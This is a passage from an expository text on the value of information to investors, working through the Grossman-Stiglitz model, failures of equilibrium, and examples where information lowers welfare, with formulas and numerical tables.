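If expert opinions of a fixed accuracy arrive more and more often, the investor comes close to knowing the drift exactly. If their error variance instead grows in proportion to their frequency, then as the frequency rises, the stream of opinions becomes equivalent to continuously watching one more noisy price, such as that of an asset she does not trade but that depends on the same economic factors. An investor who already watches such a price for free should pay less for the experts' opinions.

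### When updating makes the results worse

All these prices are positive, as Good's theorem requires, but Pohlschmidt and Zhu show that learning can make an investor worse off for a particular true drift. They compare an investor who updates her estimate of the drift from asset prices with one who never updates. Both have exponential utility and the same initial normal belief about the constant drift, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\omega$. Each follows the best strategy given her information, and Pohlschmidt and Zhu calculate how it performs on average if the true drift is $g$.

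The effect is easiest to see over a short time $s$. The updating investor's estimate moves towards the truth by $(\omega^2/\sigma^2)(g-m)s$ on average, but random price movements also push it around, with variance $\omega^4s/\sigma^2$. Her expected squared error therefore changes by about

$$\frac{\omega^2 s}{\sigma^2}\,\big[\,\omega^2 - 2(m-g)^2\,\big].$$

This is positive if $(m-g)^2 < \omega^2/2$, so updating makes her estimate worse on average when her squared error is less than half the variance of her belief. Pohlschmidt and Zhu prove that in this case, over a short enough horizon, she does worse than the investor who never updates, and that a further noisy signal makes her do even worse.

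For any horizon, they split the result into two parts. Let $h = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\omega^2T)$, the factor by which uncertainty shrinks the position of the investor who never updates. Let $G = h(m-r) - (g-r)$, where $r$ is the interest rate. $G$ is proportional to the gap between her position and the one she would hold if she knew the drift. The value of learning from prices, given $g$, is

$$\frac{e^{-rT}}{a}\big(B\,G^2 - C\big), \qquad B = \frac{1-h}{2-h}\cdot\frac{T}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1-h}{2} - \frac{\ln(2-h)}{2}.$$

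The term $BG^2$ is the *correction benefit*. It is large if the investor's initial position was badly wrong, because learning moves her away from it. The term $C$ is the *fluctuation cost*. She incurs it whatever the true drift is, because random price movements keep changing her estimate of the drift and therefore her position.

In their baseline case, the horizon is five years, volatility is 30%, the interest rate is 4% and $a$ is 0.02. The investor expects a return of 8% but is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The formula then gives:

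| True drift | Correction benefit | Fluctuation cost | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22% | 36.8 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| 4.7% | 0.0 | 4.7 | −4.7 |
| 9% | 1.0 | 4.7 | −3.7 |
| 38% | 57.4 | 4.7 | 52.8 |

Learning does harm if the true drift is between about −5% and 14%, and it does the most harm at 4.7%, where the investor who never updates happens to hold the ideal position. Under the investor's own belief, the drift has a 24.7% probability of falling in that range. This probability depends on how unsure she is at the start, and is about 44% if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points.

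This is consistent with a positive price. She has to decide whether to learn before she knows the drift, so she cannot choose to learn only when it will help. Averaged over her belief, her squared error is $\omega^2$, twice the short-horizon threshold, so she expects updating to reduce it. There is a 52% chance that her squared error is below the threshold and updating makes it worse, but these losses are small compared with the less likely gains.

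The ex ante value of learning from prices is

$$\frac{e^{-rT}}{a}\Big[\tfrac12\ln\big(1+2\omega^2B\big) - C\Big],$$

which is always positive and equals 19.6 in the baseline case. A plain average of the values for each possible drift, weighted by her belief, would be 42.4. The ex ante value is lower because the biggest gains come when the drift is far from the interest rate. Even the investor who never updates tends to do well when the drift is far above it, and an extra unit of money is then worth less.

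A more accurate signal makes an investor less likely to do worse than one who never updates. In the baseline case, the probability of doing worse falls from 24.7% with prices alone to 4.1% with an added signal that starts out ten times as precise as prices. Reducing it to 1% takes a signal that starts out about 160 times as precise as prices. A weak signal can raise the fluctuation cost slightly, but further accuracy lowers it.

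Pohlschmidt and Zhu also find many cases, especially over longer horizons, in which the extra signal improves on watching prices alone but the investor still does worse than if she had never updated. Her indifference price was based on a comparison with the trades she would have made by watching prices for free, so she may decide that she overpaid if she instead compares her results with those of a portfolio she left alone.

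## Allowing for what the asset's price reveals: the Grossman-Stiglitz equilibrium

The investors in the last section could learn from an asset's price, but nobody's orders moved it. If other traders have bought the signal, their orders move the price, and anyone can infer part of the signal from it for free. Grossman and Stiglitz calculated how much of the signal the price reveals when all traders have exponential utility and all uncertain quantities are normally distributed. We can use their result to find $c(\lambda)$, the most an investor should pay for a signal that a share $\lambda$ of traders already has.

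### The model

The asset's final value has two parts,

$$v = s + z.$$

Traders can pay a fee $c$ to observe the signal $s$, but nobody can observe the residual $z$ in advance. The signal has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, the residual has mean zero and variance $\sigma_z^2$, and the two are independent. Buying the signal therefore cuts the variance of $v$ from $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_z^2$ to $\sigma_z^2$. (Earlier the signal was usually the asset's value plus an error. Grossman and Stiglitz remark that this changes the mathematics slightly but not the results.)

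The safe asset returns exactly what a trader puts in. All traders have the same risk aversion $a$, and there are so many of them that no single order affects the price.

The model's noise comes from the supply of the asset per trader, $x$, which is also random, with mean $\bar x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and is independent of both parts of the asset's value. Balvers (2001), in *Information and Asset Pricing*, justifies this noise by noting that people often have to sell assets because they need cash, whatever the assets are worth. Traders don't observe the supply, so when the price rises they can't be sure whether informed traders have had good news or fewer people than usual are selling.

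An informed trader's posterior for $v$ has mean $s$ and variance $\sigma_z^2$. By the one-period rule from the normal model, she holds

$$\phi_I = \frac{s - P}{a\sigma_z^2}$$

units. The price tells her nothing more about $v$, because it depends only on $s$, which she knows, and on supply, which is unrelated to $v$.

An uninformed trader uses the price as her signal and holds

$$\phi_U = \frac{E[v\,|\,P] - P}{a\,\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,P)}.$$

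To do this she has to know how prices and values are related. Grossman and Stiglitz assume she has learned this by watching the price and the eventual value many times.

### Reading the signal from the price

The price adjusts until traders want to hold exactly what is available:

$$\lambda\,\frac{s-P}{a\sigma_z^2} + (1-\lambda)\,\phi_U(P) = x.$$

If we move everything that depends on the price to the right, this becomes

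$$s - \frac{a\sigma_z^2}{\lambda}\,x = P - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,a\sigma_z^2}{\lambda}\,\phi_U(P).$$

An uninformed trader knows everything on the right, since she sees the price and knows how much traders like her demand at that price. She can therefore work out the left side, which is the signal minus a multiple of the supply. Adding back the average supply, which she also knows, gives her

$$w = s - \frac{a\sigma_z^2}{\lambda}\,(x - \bar x).$$

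So she can infer from the price the signal plus an error with variance $(a\sigma_z^2/\lambda)^2\sigma_x^2$. The error is small if supply varies little, if many traders are informed, or if informed traders respond strongly to the signal because they are not very risk-averse or face little residual risk.

Theorem 1 of Grossman and Stiglitz is that an equilibrium price of this kind exists and is a straight-line function of $w$. Writing $V$ for $\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,P)$, it is

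$$P = \frac{\lambda\,w/\sigma_z^2 + (1-\lambda)\,E[v\,|\,w]/V - a\bar x}{\lambda/\sigma_z^2 + (1-\lambda)/V}.$$

The price is a weighted average of $w$ and the uninformed traders' estimate of $v$, minus a discount that compensates traders for holding a risky asset. If nobody is informed, the price depends only on supply and contains no information about $v$.

For example, let $a$ and all three variances equal 1, let the signal average 10 and the supply average one unit per trader, and suppose that 73.6% of traders are informed. The price is then about

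$$P = 8.88 + 0.88\,(s-10) - 1.20\,(x-1).$$

| | Signal | Supply per trader | Price | Units an informed trader holds | Units an uninformed trader holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything average | 10 | 1.00 | 8.88 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| Good signal | 11 | 1.00 | 9.77 | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| Low supply | 10 | 0.26 | 9.77 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The uninformed trader can't distinguish the last two rows. In both, she raises her estimate of $v$ from 10 to 10.35, but the price rises by 0.88, so she sells about half of what she would otherwise have held. Selling is right in the third row, where the asset's value hasn't changed, but a mistake in the second. Cespa and Vives (2008), in *Rational Expectations and Market Microstructure in Financial Markets*, compare uninformed traders to market makers because these traders buy when the price is low and sell when it is high without knowing whether the other side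 is better informed.

Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, prove that the price can't reveal more than $w$ if it varies continuously with the signal and the supply. If two combinations of signal and supply had the same $w$ but different prices, the price would pass through the value halfway between them on a path from one to the other that kept $w$ constant. It would also pass through that value on a detour through combinations with a different $w$. One price would then go with two values of $w$, which the market-clearing equation rules out. The straight-line price is therefore the only continuous one.

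Pálvölgyi and Venter find other equilibria, in which the price is a discontinuous function of the signal and supply. The possible combinations of signal and supply fall into separate regions, each with its own range of prices, so an uninformed trader can also infer the region from the price. She might learn, for instance, that a good signal has coincided with heavy selling rather than a bad signal with light selling. With enough regions, she learns the signal almost exactly, so buying it is worth almost nothing. It is hard to see how traders would coordinate on such a price, so the rest of this section uses the continuous one.

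### The advantage of being informed

Theorem 2 compares the expected utility of the two groups before anyone sees the signal or the price:

$$\frac{E[U(\text{informed})]}{E[U(\text{uninformed})]} = e^{ac}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,P)}}.$$

Given the price, an uninformed trader has a normal belief about $v$ with variance $\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,P)$, which serves as the prior in the single investor's problem. The signal would reduce her variance to $\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,s) = \sigma_z^2$. We showed earlier that the ratio of her expected utilities depends only on the fee and the two variances, not on the price or the return she expects. The ratio is therefore the same at every price, so averaging over prices doesn't change it.

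It therefore also makes no difference whether a trader decides to buy the signal before or after seeing the asset's price, because her reservation price for the signal is the same at every price the asset might reach.

Grossman and Stiglitz's traders initially own some of the asset, so its price affects their wealth, but this effect cancels too under exponential utility. The formula requires a trader's initial holding to be unrelated to the total supply. Otherwise she could use her holding to estimate the supply, and so infer the signal from the price more accurately than the formula allows for.

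Exponential utility is always negative, so a higher ratio means that informed traders are worse off. In the example, if everyone has bought the signal for 0.25, the ratio is 1.048. An informed trader's expected utility is then 4.8% further below zero than it would be if she alone gave up the signal and kept the fee. As Balvers notes, this is why the ratio rises with the share of informed traders even though buying the signal becomes less attractive. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio by $a$ gives the amount of money by which the fee exceeds what the signal is worth to her, here 0.047.

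### A reservation price for each share of buyers

Grossman and Stiglitz define two quantities,

$$m = \Big(\frac{a\sigma_z^2}{\lambda}\Big)^2\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_s^2}, \qquad n = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_z^2}.$$

The ratio $m$ is the variance of the error in $w$ divided by the variance of the signal, so a high $m$ means a noisy price. Price informativeness, the squared correlation between the price and the signal, is $1/(1+m)$. The ratio $n$ measures the quality of the signal and is the variance the signal explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained.

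Someone who has seen only the price still faces the residual variance $\sigma_z^2$ and a fraction $m/(1+m)$ of the signal's variance. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(v\,|\,P) = \sigma_z^2\Big(1 + \frac{nm}{1+m}\Big).$$

Putting this into Theorem 2 and setting the ratio equal to 1 gives the reservation price,

$$c(\lambda) = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{nm}{1+m}\Big).$$

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, $m$ grows without limit and $m/(1+m)$ approaches 1, which leaves

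$$c(0) = \frac{1}{2a}\ln(1+n) = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_z^2}.$$

This is the price we found for a single investor. In *Asset Pricing under Asymmetric Information*, Brunnermeier (2015) derives the willingness to pay for a signal, first without an asset price to learn from and then with one, and the two formulas differ only in the initial variance. An investor can therefore use the single-investor formula if she replaces her prior variance with the variance that remains after she has learned from the asset's price.

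She pays $1/a$ for each nat of mutual information that she can't get from the asset's price. The price has the same role here as the first analyst's forecast in the earlier example.

With $a$ and all the variances equal to 1, $n$ is 1 and $m$ is $1/\lambda^2$:

| Share who have the signal | Price informativeness | Variance left after seeing the price | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.347 |
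| 25% | 0.06 | 1.94 | 0.332 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.294 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 1.64 | 0.247 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.203 |

The first few buyers hardly affect what the signal is worth to the next trader, because noise hides their orders. The signal is still worth 0.203 when everyone has it, because a trader without it could recover only half of its variance from the price.

In the formula, the informed traders' advantage shrinks as their numbers grow only because the price reveals more. The other reason given earlier, that fewer uninformed traders are left to profit from, has no effect, because $\lambda$ enters only through $m$. If the share of informed traders and the standard deviation of supply both doubled, price informativeness and the reservation price would stay the same, even though there would be fewer uninformed traders. More competition does change the profits an informed trader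 can expect, but she would face the same price without the signal, so this effect cancels out of the comparison.

### How many traders buy

By Theorem 3, there is only one information-market equilibrium, given the continuous price, because the ratio of expected utilities rises steadily with $\lambda$.

In terms of the reservation price, nobody buys at a fee above $c(0)$ and everybody buys at a fee below $c(1)$. In between, traders buy until $c(\lambda)$ equals the fee. In the example, a fee of 0.25 requires

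$$1 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2} = e^{0.5},$$

so $\lambda$ is 0.736. About 74% of traders buy, and price informativeness is 0.35. The signal contains 0.347 nats of information about the asset. An uninformed trader gets 0.097 of them from the price, and the remaining 0.250 are worth exactly the fee.

If the variance of supply halved and 74% of traders still bought the signal, price informativeness would rise to 0.52 and the signal would be worth only 0.196 to each of them. Some would therefore stop buying it, and the price would become less informative because there would be fewer informed orders. The share of informed traders would fall until it reached 52%, where price informativeness is 0.35 again.

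The two effects cancel exactly because the fee determines how much the price can reveal. Setting $c(\lambda)$ equal to the fee and solving for price informativeness gives

$$\frac{1}{1+m} = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}.$$

The variance of supply does not appear. Traders are indifferent between buying the signal and not buying it only if the signal removes a particular amount of variance beyond what the price removes, and this amount depends on the fee, their risk aversion and the quality of the signal. Whatever the noise is, the share of buyers adjusts until the price leaves that amount for the signal to remove. Since $m$ depends on $\sigma_x$ and $\lambda$ only through $\sigma_x/\lambda$, the share of buyers changes in proportion to the standard deviation of supply. Halving the variance divides the standard deviation by 1.41, so the share of buyers falls from 74% to 52%.

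The cancellation stops once every trader has bought the signal, which happens in the example when the variance of supply reaches about 1.85. Any further noise makes the price less informative. As the noise shrinks towards zero, so does the share of traders who buy the signal, while price informativeness stays at 0.35. With no noise at all, no equilibrium exists.

### Changes in the fee, the traders and the signal

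Theorem 4 gives the effects of changing the other parameters when some traders buy the signal and others don't. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time, starting from the example with a fee of 0.25.

| Change | Share who buy | Price informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.35 |
| Variance of supply 1.5 | 90% | 0.35 |
| Variance of both the signal and the residual 1.5 | 90% | 0.35 |
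| Fee 0.22 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Fee 0.30 | 47% | 0.18 |
| Risk aversion 1.2 | 56% | 0.18 |
| Risk aversion 0.5 | 79% | 0.72 |
| Risk aversion 0.25 | 64% | 0.87 |

A lower fee leads more investors to buy the signal, which makes the price more informative. Making the asset riskier without changing the quality of the signal has an effect like adding noise. Informed traders become more cautious, so it takes more of them to make the price equally informative.

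Lower risk aversion always makes the price more informative, but it can raise or lower the number of buyers, an effect Theorem 4 does not cover. Less risk-averse traders will pay more for the signal at any given level of price informativeness, but they also trade more on it, so fewer of them are needed to make the price informative. In the example, the share of buyers peaks at about 82%, when $a$ is roughly 0.7.

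A better signal has a similar double effect. In the next table, the signal explains a growing share of the asset's variance, while the total variance stays at 2 and the fee at 0.25.

| Share of the asset's variance the signal explains | Most a lone buyer would pay | Share who buy | Price informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.26 | 22% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 74% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 84% | 0.57 |
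| 75% | 0.69 | 78% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 53% | 0.93 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 18% | 0.99 |

At first the number of buyers rises with the quality of the signal. But an informed trader with a very good signal faces little risk, so she trades very large amounts whenever the price differs from $s$. A small group of such traders keeps the price close to $s$, so everyone else can read the signal from the price. In the last row, a lone buyer would pay 2.30, more than nine times the fee, but once 18% of traders have the signal, the next trader would pay at most 0.25.

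Grossman and Stiglitz show that the turning point is at $m = n/(n+1)$. In the example, $n$ is about 1.68 there, and the signal explains 63% of the variance. Beyond that point, improving the signal helps the traders who infer it from the price more than those who buy it.

Interest on the safe asset again raises the cost of the fee in end-of-period money, so with a safe return of $R$ the first factor in Theorem 2 should be $e^{aRc}$. Grossman and Stiglitz allow for any safe return in their model but leave it out of this formula. Keiber (2007), in *Reconsidering the impossibility of informationally efficient markets*, finds that a higher safe return makes the asset's price less informative, an effect Grossman and Stiglitz missed. In the example, a return of 5% cuts the share of buyers from 74% to 67% and price informativeness from 0.35 to 0.31.

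### What becomes of a fair price

In this market, any fee between 0.203 and 0.347 leaves traders indifferent between paying it and trading without the signal, because the share of buyers adjusts until the signal is worth the fee. If the fee rises from 0.25 to 0.30, more than a third of the buyers drop out, and the signal becomes worth exactly 0.30 to those who remain. Indifference is therefore a weak test of whether a fee is fair, and finding which of these fees a seller would choose is a separate problem.

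Informed traders can earn more on average than uninformed ones even when traders are indifferent about buying the signal. At a fee of 0.25, an informed trader in the example expects a profit of 2.70 before the fee and an uninformed trader expects 1.25, which leaves the informed trader 1.21 ahead after the fee. She is no better off, because she also bears more risk. Comparing the average profits of subscribers and non-subscribers therefore overstates the benefit of buying the signal.

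In Cespa and Vives's version of the model, the traders' profits come from separate noise traders, who supply the asset and lose an average of 2.32 for each trader in the market. Of this, 1.12 is the ordinary discount on a risky asset. The other 1.20 arises because the price is lowest when noise traders are selling most. Cespa and Vives call the assumption of noise traders unsatisfactory because it leaves unexplained why anyone would accept such losses. They replace noise traders with people who use the market to hedge a risk they already have, such as the uncertain value of a crop.

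A trader can also be willing to pay for the signal and still wish that nobody could buy it. At a fee of 0.25, the chance to trade has a certainty equivalent of 0.45 for informed and uninformed traders alike. If the signal were not for sale, the certainty equivalent would be 0.88. Without the signal, the asset is riskier for everyone, and the noise traders have to offer a larger discount to sell it. Their losses would be 4 per trader, so they gain from the signal's existence. Good's theorem takes the behavior of the asset's price as given, so it still holds for each trader but not for all of them together, since their purchases change that behavior. The reservation price $c(\lambda)$ measures what the signal is worth to one more buyer, and can't be added up to find the signal's value to the whole market.

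### Does the number of buyers adjust in practice?

Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, tested both halves of the theory in laboratory markets for an asset with an uncertain dividend. In some markets, a fixed number of the highest bidders received information about the dividend, which fixed the share of informed traders and left the fee to adjust. The fee fell close to zero, as the model predicts when the asset's price reveals nearly everything. Sunder also found that a model with full revelation predicted prices and profits better than one in which traders learn nothing from the price. In other markets the fee was fixed, and Sunder reports that the number of buyers and the informativeness of the market adjusted so that buyers could recover the fee.

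Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, found that traders bought too much information, and that those who bought it lost money on average after paying for it. The losses did not shrink over time. Less risk-averse traders bought more, as the theory predicts. Traders with less experience of financial markets also bought more, as did those with larger endowments, although endowments should make no difference under constant absolute risk aversion.

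If real traders also buy too much information, the posted fee overstates what the signal is worth. Suppose that 90% of traders in the example buy the signal at 0.25, when only 74% should. The asset's price then reveals more than it would in equilibrium, and an investor deciding whether to join them should pay no more than 0.22.

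## Checking whether the market for information has an equilibrium

In the last section's example, 74% of the traders bought the signal at a fee of 0.25. The others could infer only part of it from the asset's price, because they didn't know how much of the asset was for sale. If traders know the supply, they can infer the whole signal from the price, and the market for information may have no equilibrium.

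### When nothing hides the signal

An uninformed trader can work out $w$ from the price, which is the signal minus a multiple of the surprise in supply. Without surprises, $w$ is the signal itself. This is true however few traders are informed, because she knows how strongly their orders move the price and can allow for it. The ratio $m$ is therefore zero whenever anyone is informed, and the reservation price has a jump:

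$$c(0) = \frac{1}{2a}\ln(1+n), \qquad c(\lambda) = 0 \;\text{ for every } \lambda > 0.$$

With $a = 1$ and $n = 1$, the signal is worth 0.347 to a trader if nobody else has it and nothing if anybody else does. At a fee of 0.25, each trader wants to buy it if nobody else has. But once some traders have bought it, each of them would rather keep the 0.25 and infer the signal from the price.

Theorem 5 of Grossman and Stiglitz says that without noise there is no equilibrium if and only if

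$$e^{ac} < \sqrt{1+n}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into $c < c(0)$. In the example, $e^{0.25}$ is 1.284, which is less than $\sqrt2$, or 1.414, so there is no equilibrium. At a fee of 0.40, $e^{0.40}$ is 1.492 and an equilibrium exists, but only because the signal costs more than even a lone buyer would pay.

The theorem also covers a signal that reveals the asset's value exactly. Informed traders then face no risk, so they buy or sell until the price equals the signal. As a result, there is no equilibrium at any fee, even when supply is random.

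The indifference price is still well defined for each $\lambda$, but it doesn't equal the fee at any $\lambda$. An investor who doesn't know whether anyone else has bought the signal can't tell whether it is worth 0.347 or nothing.

A little noise in supply restores the equilibrium, but hardly anyone trades. If the standard deviation of supply is 0.01 instead of 1, about 0.7% of traders buy the signal. Their net purchases average about 0.005 units per trader in the market, compared with a supply of one unit per trader. Grossman and Stiglitz argue that, because running a market costs money, it would close before the noise reached zero.

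They also argue that opening a new market can remove the noise. Suppose traders can buy a second security that pays 1 if the asset ends above its average value. An uninformed trader then sees two prices and has two unknowns to infer, the signal and the supply. Under weak assumptions she can infer both, so the equilibrium disappears again.

### Partial revelation without noise

Theorem 5 assumes exponential utility. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) argues that with constant relative risk aversion, prices can reveal only part of what traders know, even without noise. In the model, an asset pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and at least three groups of traders each receive a different signal.

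Suppose at first that traders ignore what they could learn from the price. The table shows two sets of signals that contain the same evidence when combined.

| Chance of a payoff of 1, by each group's own signal | Chance given all three signals | Price, exponential utility | Price, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88%, 12%, 88% | 88% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 66%, 66%, 66% | 88% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

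Bayes' rule combines independent signals by adding their log-odds, $\ln(q/(1-q))$. With exponential utility, a trader's position is proportional to the difference between her log-odds and the log-odds implied by the price, so the log-odds of the market-clearing price are the average of the three groups' log-odds. A trader can multiply that average by three to recover the combined evidence. With logarithmic utility, the price averages the groups' probabilities instead. Prices can then differ even when the combined evidence is the same, and a single price can result from different combined evidence.

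In the next case, traders learn from the price. With exponential utility, they all put the probability at 88%, the price rises to 0.88, and nobody trades or would pay for a signal. With relative risk aversion of 0.5 and the signals in the first row, Breugem computes a price of 0.79. The two optimistic groups still put the probability at 88% and the pessimistic group puts it at 67%, so the groups trade with each other and a further signal is worth paying for. He concludes that at some fees, some traders buy the signal and others don't, even without noise traders.

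The effect shrinks quickly as risk aversion rises. In his calculations, the price leaves unexplained 8.8% of the variation in the combined evidence when relative risk aversion is 0.5, and 1.6% when it is 4.

It also requires several different signals, whereas everyone who pays in Grossman and Stiglitz's market sees the same one. Assume that better news makes informed traders want more. If two values of that signal led to the same price, uninformed traders would hold the same amount in both cases but informed traders would hold more after the better signal, so the two totals couldn't both equal a fixed supply. The price must therefore differ for each value, whatever the traders' utility, and the market in Theorem 5 still has no equilibrium under relative risk aversion.

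The fully revealing price also remains an equilibrium in Breugem's model, whatever the utility function. If everybody thinks the probability is 88% and the price is 0.88, nobody wants to trade and the market clears. Breugem favours the partially revealing equilibrium, arguing that a market with noise approaches it as the noise vanishes. But his proposition assumes that the equilibrium is unique at every level of noise, including zero, and he has already found two equilibria at zero noise.

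The indifference price is therefore zero in the fully revealing equilibrium and positive in the other. There, an investor with logarithmic utility can still use Kelly's formula, $W(1-e^{-I})$, if $I$ measures only the information in the signal that the asset's price does not already reveal.

### Full revelation with noise

Even with noise, an uninformed trader can sometimes infer the signal almost exactly from the price, as with the discontinuous prices of Pálvölgyi and Venter mentioned in the last section. Their construction uses the price that would clear the market if everybody had the signal, $s - a\sigma_z^2x$. With thresholds marked on the price scale, say every 0.25, they construct an equilibrium in which the actual price always falls between the same two thresholds as this full-information price.

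An uninformed trader then learns $w$ exactly and the full-information price to within 0.25. Both depend only on the signal and the supply, so she can nearly solve for these two unknowns. If half of the traders are informed, she can place the signal within an interval of length 0.5. About 0.02 of its variance then remains, compared with 0.80 under the continuous price. The signal is therefore worth about 0.01 to her instead of 0.294.

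At a fee of 0.25, the half who bought the signal would regret paying for it. If nobody buys, the price carries no information and the signal is again worth 0.347, which is more than the fee. Pálvölgyi and Venter conclude that the paradox returns.

This failure is weaker than the one in Theorem 5, because the equilibrium with 74% informed and a continuous price still exists. But $\lambda$ no longer determines the indifference price. An investor also has to know how other traders interpret the asset's price, which she can't determine from the model.

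### When a signal is worth more because others have it

So far, each purchase has made the signal less valuable to the next trader. Barlevy and Veronesi's *Information Acquisition in Financial Markets* (2000) claimed that purchases could instead make the signal more valuable, so that traders would buy because others were buying. Chamley's *On "Acquisition of information in Financial Markets"* (2008) showed that the claim was false in their model. In a 2007 correction, Barlevy and Veronesi accepted that they had used the wrong expression for the value of information, and produced new examples in which the effect does occur, by adding noise that is correlated with the asset's value. As a source of this noise, they suggest that some holders sell the asset in good times to pay for profitable projects of their own.

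In the simplest example, traders are risk-neutral, have one unit of money each and can't sell short. The asset will be worth either 10 or 5, and noise traders sell either a small amount or a slightly larger one.

| Asset's value | Noise traders' sales | Probability | Price if nobody is informed | Price if 10% are informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low | 5% | 6.67 | 7.33 |
| 10 | High | 50% | 7.27 | 7.27 |
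| 5 | Low | 40% | 6.67 | 7.27 |
| 5 | High | 5% | 7.27 | 6.61 |

If nobody is informed, traders can infer from the price how much the noise traders are selling. Heavy selling usually accompanies a valuable asset, so uninformed traders buy at 7.27 and stay out at 6.67. They are wrong only 10% of the time, and the signal is worth 0.04 to them.

If 10% of traders are informed, a price of 7.27 can result from heavy selling of a good asset or light selling of a bad one. Uninformed traders still buy at that price because the asset is worth 7.78 on average, but they now overpay 40% of the time. The signal's value rises to 0.125.

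For any other positive share of informed traders, the price reveals everything and the signal is worth nothing. So at a fee of 0.125 there are two equilibria, one in which nobody buys the signal and one in which 10% of traders do. At 0.08, the only equilibrium is the one without buyers. At 0.02 there is no equilibrium, for much the same reason as in Theorem 5.

Barlevy and Veronesi admit that this example depends on carefully chosen numbers. They give another in which the signal's value stays flat until half of the traders are informed, then rises over a range before it falls.

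Other models reach similar results through different mechanisms. *Complementarities in information acquisition* (2007) studies traders who plan to sell before the asset pays out. Such a trader profits from good news only if the price has risen to reflect it by the time she sells, which is more likely if other traders have learned the news too.

In Veldkamp's *Media Frenzies in Markets for Financial Information* (2006), the effect works through the fee. Information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so each buyer pays less when many buy. Suppose that producing the signal in our example (with noise restored) costs 0.15 per trader in the market, and competition keeps the fee at each buyer's share of the cost.

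| Share who buy | Fee | What the signal is worth to the next trader |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.332 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.294 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.247 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.203 |

As usual, the signal's value falls as more traders buy it, but the fee falls faster. If fewer than about 51% of traders buy, the fee exceeds the signal's value and buyers drop out until none are left. If more than that buy, the remaining traders join until everyone buys. Veldkamp uses switches between such equilibria to explain surges of prices and media coverage in emerging stock markets. When information is plentiful, the asset is less risky and its price is higher.

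In all these cases, the indifference price is well defined once the investor knows how many others will buy. But the equation that sets this price equal to the fee can have several solutions, and when it does, she can't predict from the fee and her own preferences what share of the market will buy.

### Information that destroys insurance

Even if the market reaches an equilibrium, the price each investor is willing to pay may be a poor guide to whether the information does any good. In a classic 1971 demonstration, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can leave people worse off by removing their opportunities to share risk (recounted in Muendler, 2005, *The Action Value of Information and the Natural Transparency Limit*).

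Two farmers live in neighbouring valleys. Rain will fall on only one valley, each equally likely, and the farmer there will harvest \$40 while the other gets nothing. If both have $a = 0.01$, each values her prospects at about \$18. If they agree to split the harvest, each gets \$20 for certain.

Now suppose a forecaster announces where the rain will fall before the farmers sign. The lucky farmer has no reason to share, so there is no agreement. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces a gamble worth \$18 again, and would pay up to \$2 to keep the forecaster quiet.

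Yet either farmer would pay about \$9.50 to hear the forecast secretly. Assuming her neighbour suspects nothing, she would sign only if the rain was going to miss her, and so would end up with \$40 or \$20. Her indifference price measures what she can gain at her neighbour's expense, because the forecast doesn't produce any more grain.

### Signals that lower the asset's return

Muendler identifies another loss, which arises even if investors have no risks to share. Investors demand a higher return for holding a risky asset. Information makes the asset less risky, so its price rises and the return falls.

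In Muendler's model, a limited number of identical investors with exponential utility can buy any number of signals, and the asset's price reveals all of them. An equilibrium exists, even though the situation resembles the one in Theorem 5. Each investor knows that if she doesn't buy a signal, the price may never reveal it, and a signal helps her decide how much to spend now and how much to save.

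The next table uses the parameters of Muendler's main illustration. They are extreme, since without signals the asset is expected to pay 15 times its cost.

| Signals bought in total | Expected payoff as a multiple of the asset's cost | Value of the latest signal to each investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 3.8 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 3.3 | −0.010 |

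At a fee of 0.10, one investor buys one signal and everyone else reads it from the price. If there are ten investors, a second signal would be worth 0.39 to them together, but nobody buys it because each would get only 0.039, less than the fee. Up to the third signal, the market provides too little information. Investors would pay to prevent the release of the fourth signal and any after it, and Muendler calls the point where this begins the natural transparency limit. If the asset's value and the signals are normally distributed, as in our other examples, the limit comes before the first signal.

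A negative price for a signal is consistent with Good's theorem, which takes asset prices as given. Muendler's price includes the effect of everybody's reaction to the signal, so it measures how the release of the information affects an investor. Knowing something that others don't gives an investor no advantage here, because the asset's price reveals every signal.

Muendler concludes that governments should make information cheaper to acquire instead of publishing it, since investors will stop buying information before they reach the limit. But both this advice and Muendler's test of efficiency leave out the asset's issuer, who receives the higher price. Part of what investors lose from the fourth signal is therefore a gain to the issuer.

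### Paying for a chance of being informed

As we saw, the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's market face a similar dilemma. He, Shi and Tolotti (2019), in *The Social Value of Asymmetric Information Revisited*, illustrate it with two players, who can stand for two halves of the market. The signal is free, the average supply is zero, and $a$ and all the variances are 1. Converted into certainty equivalents, the chance to trade is worth these amounts to each player:

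| | Other player informed | Other player uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Uninformed | 0.28 | 0.55 |

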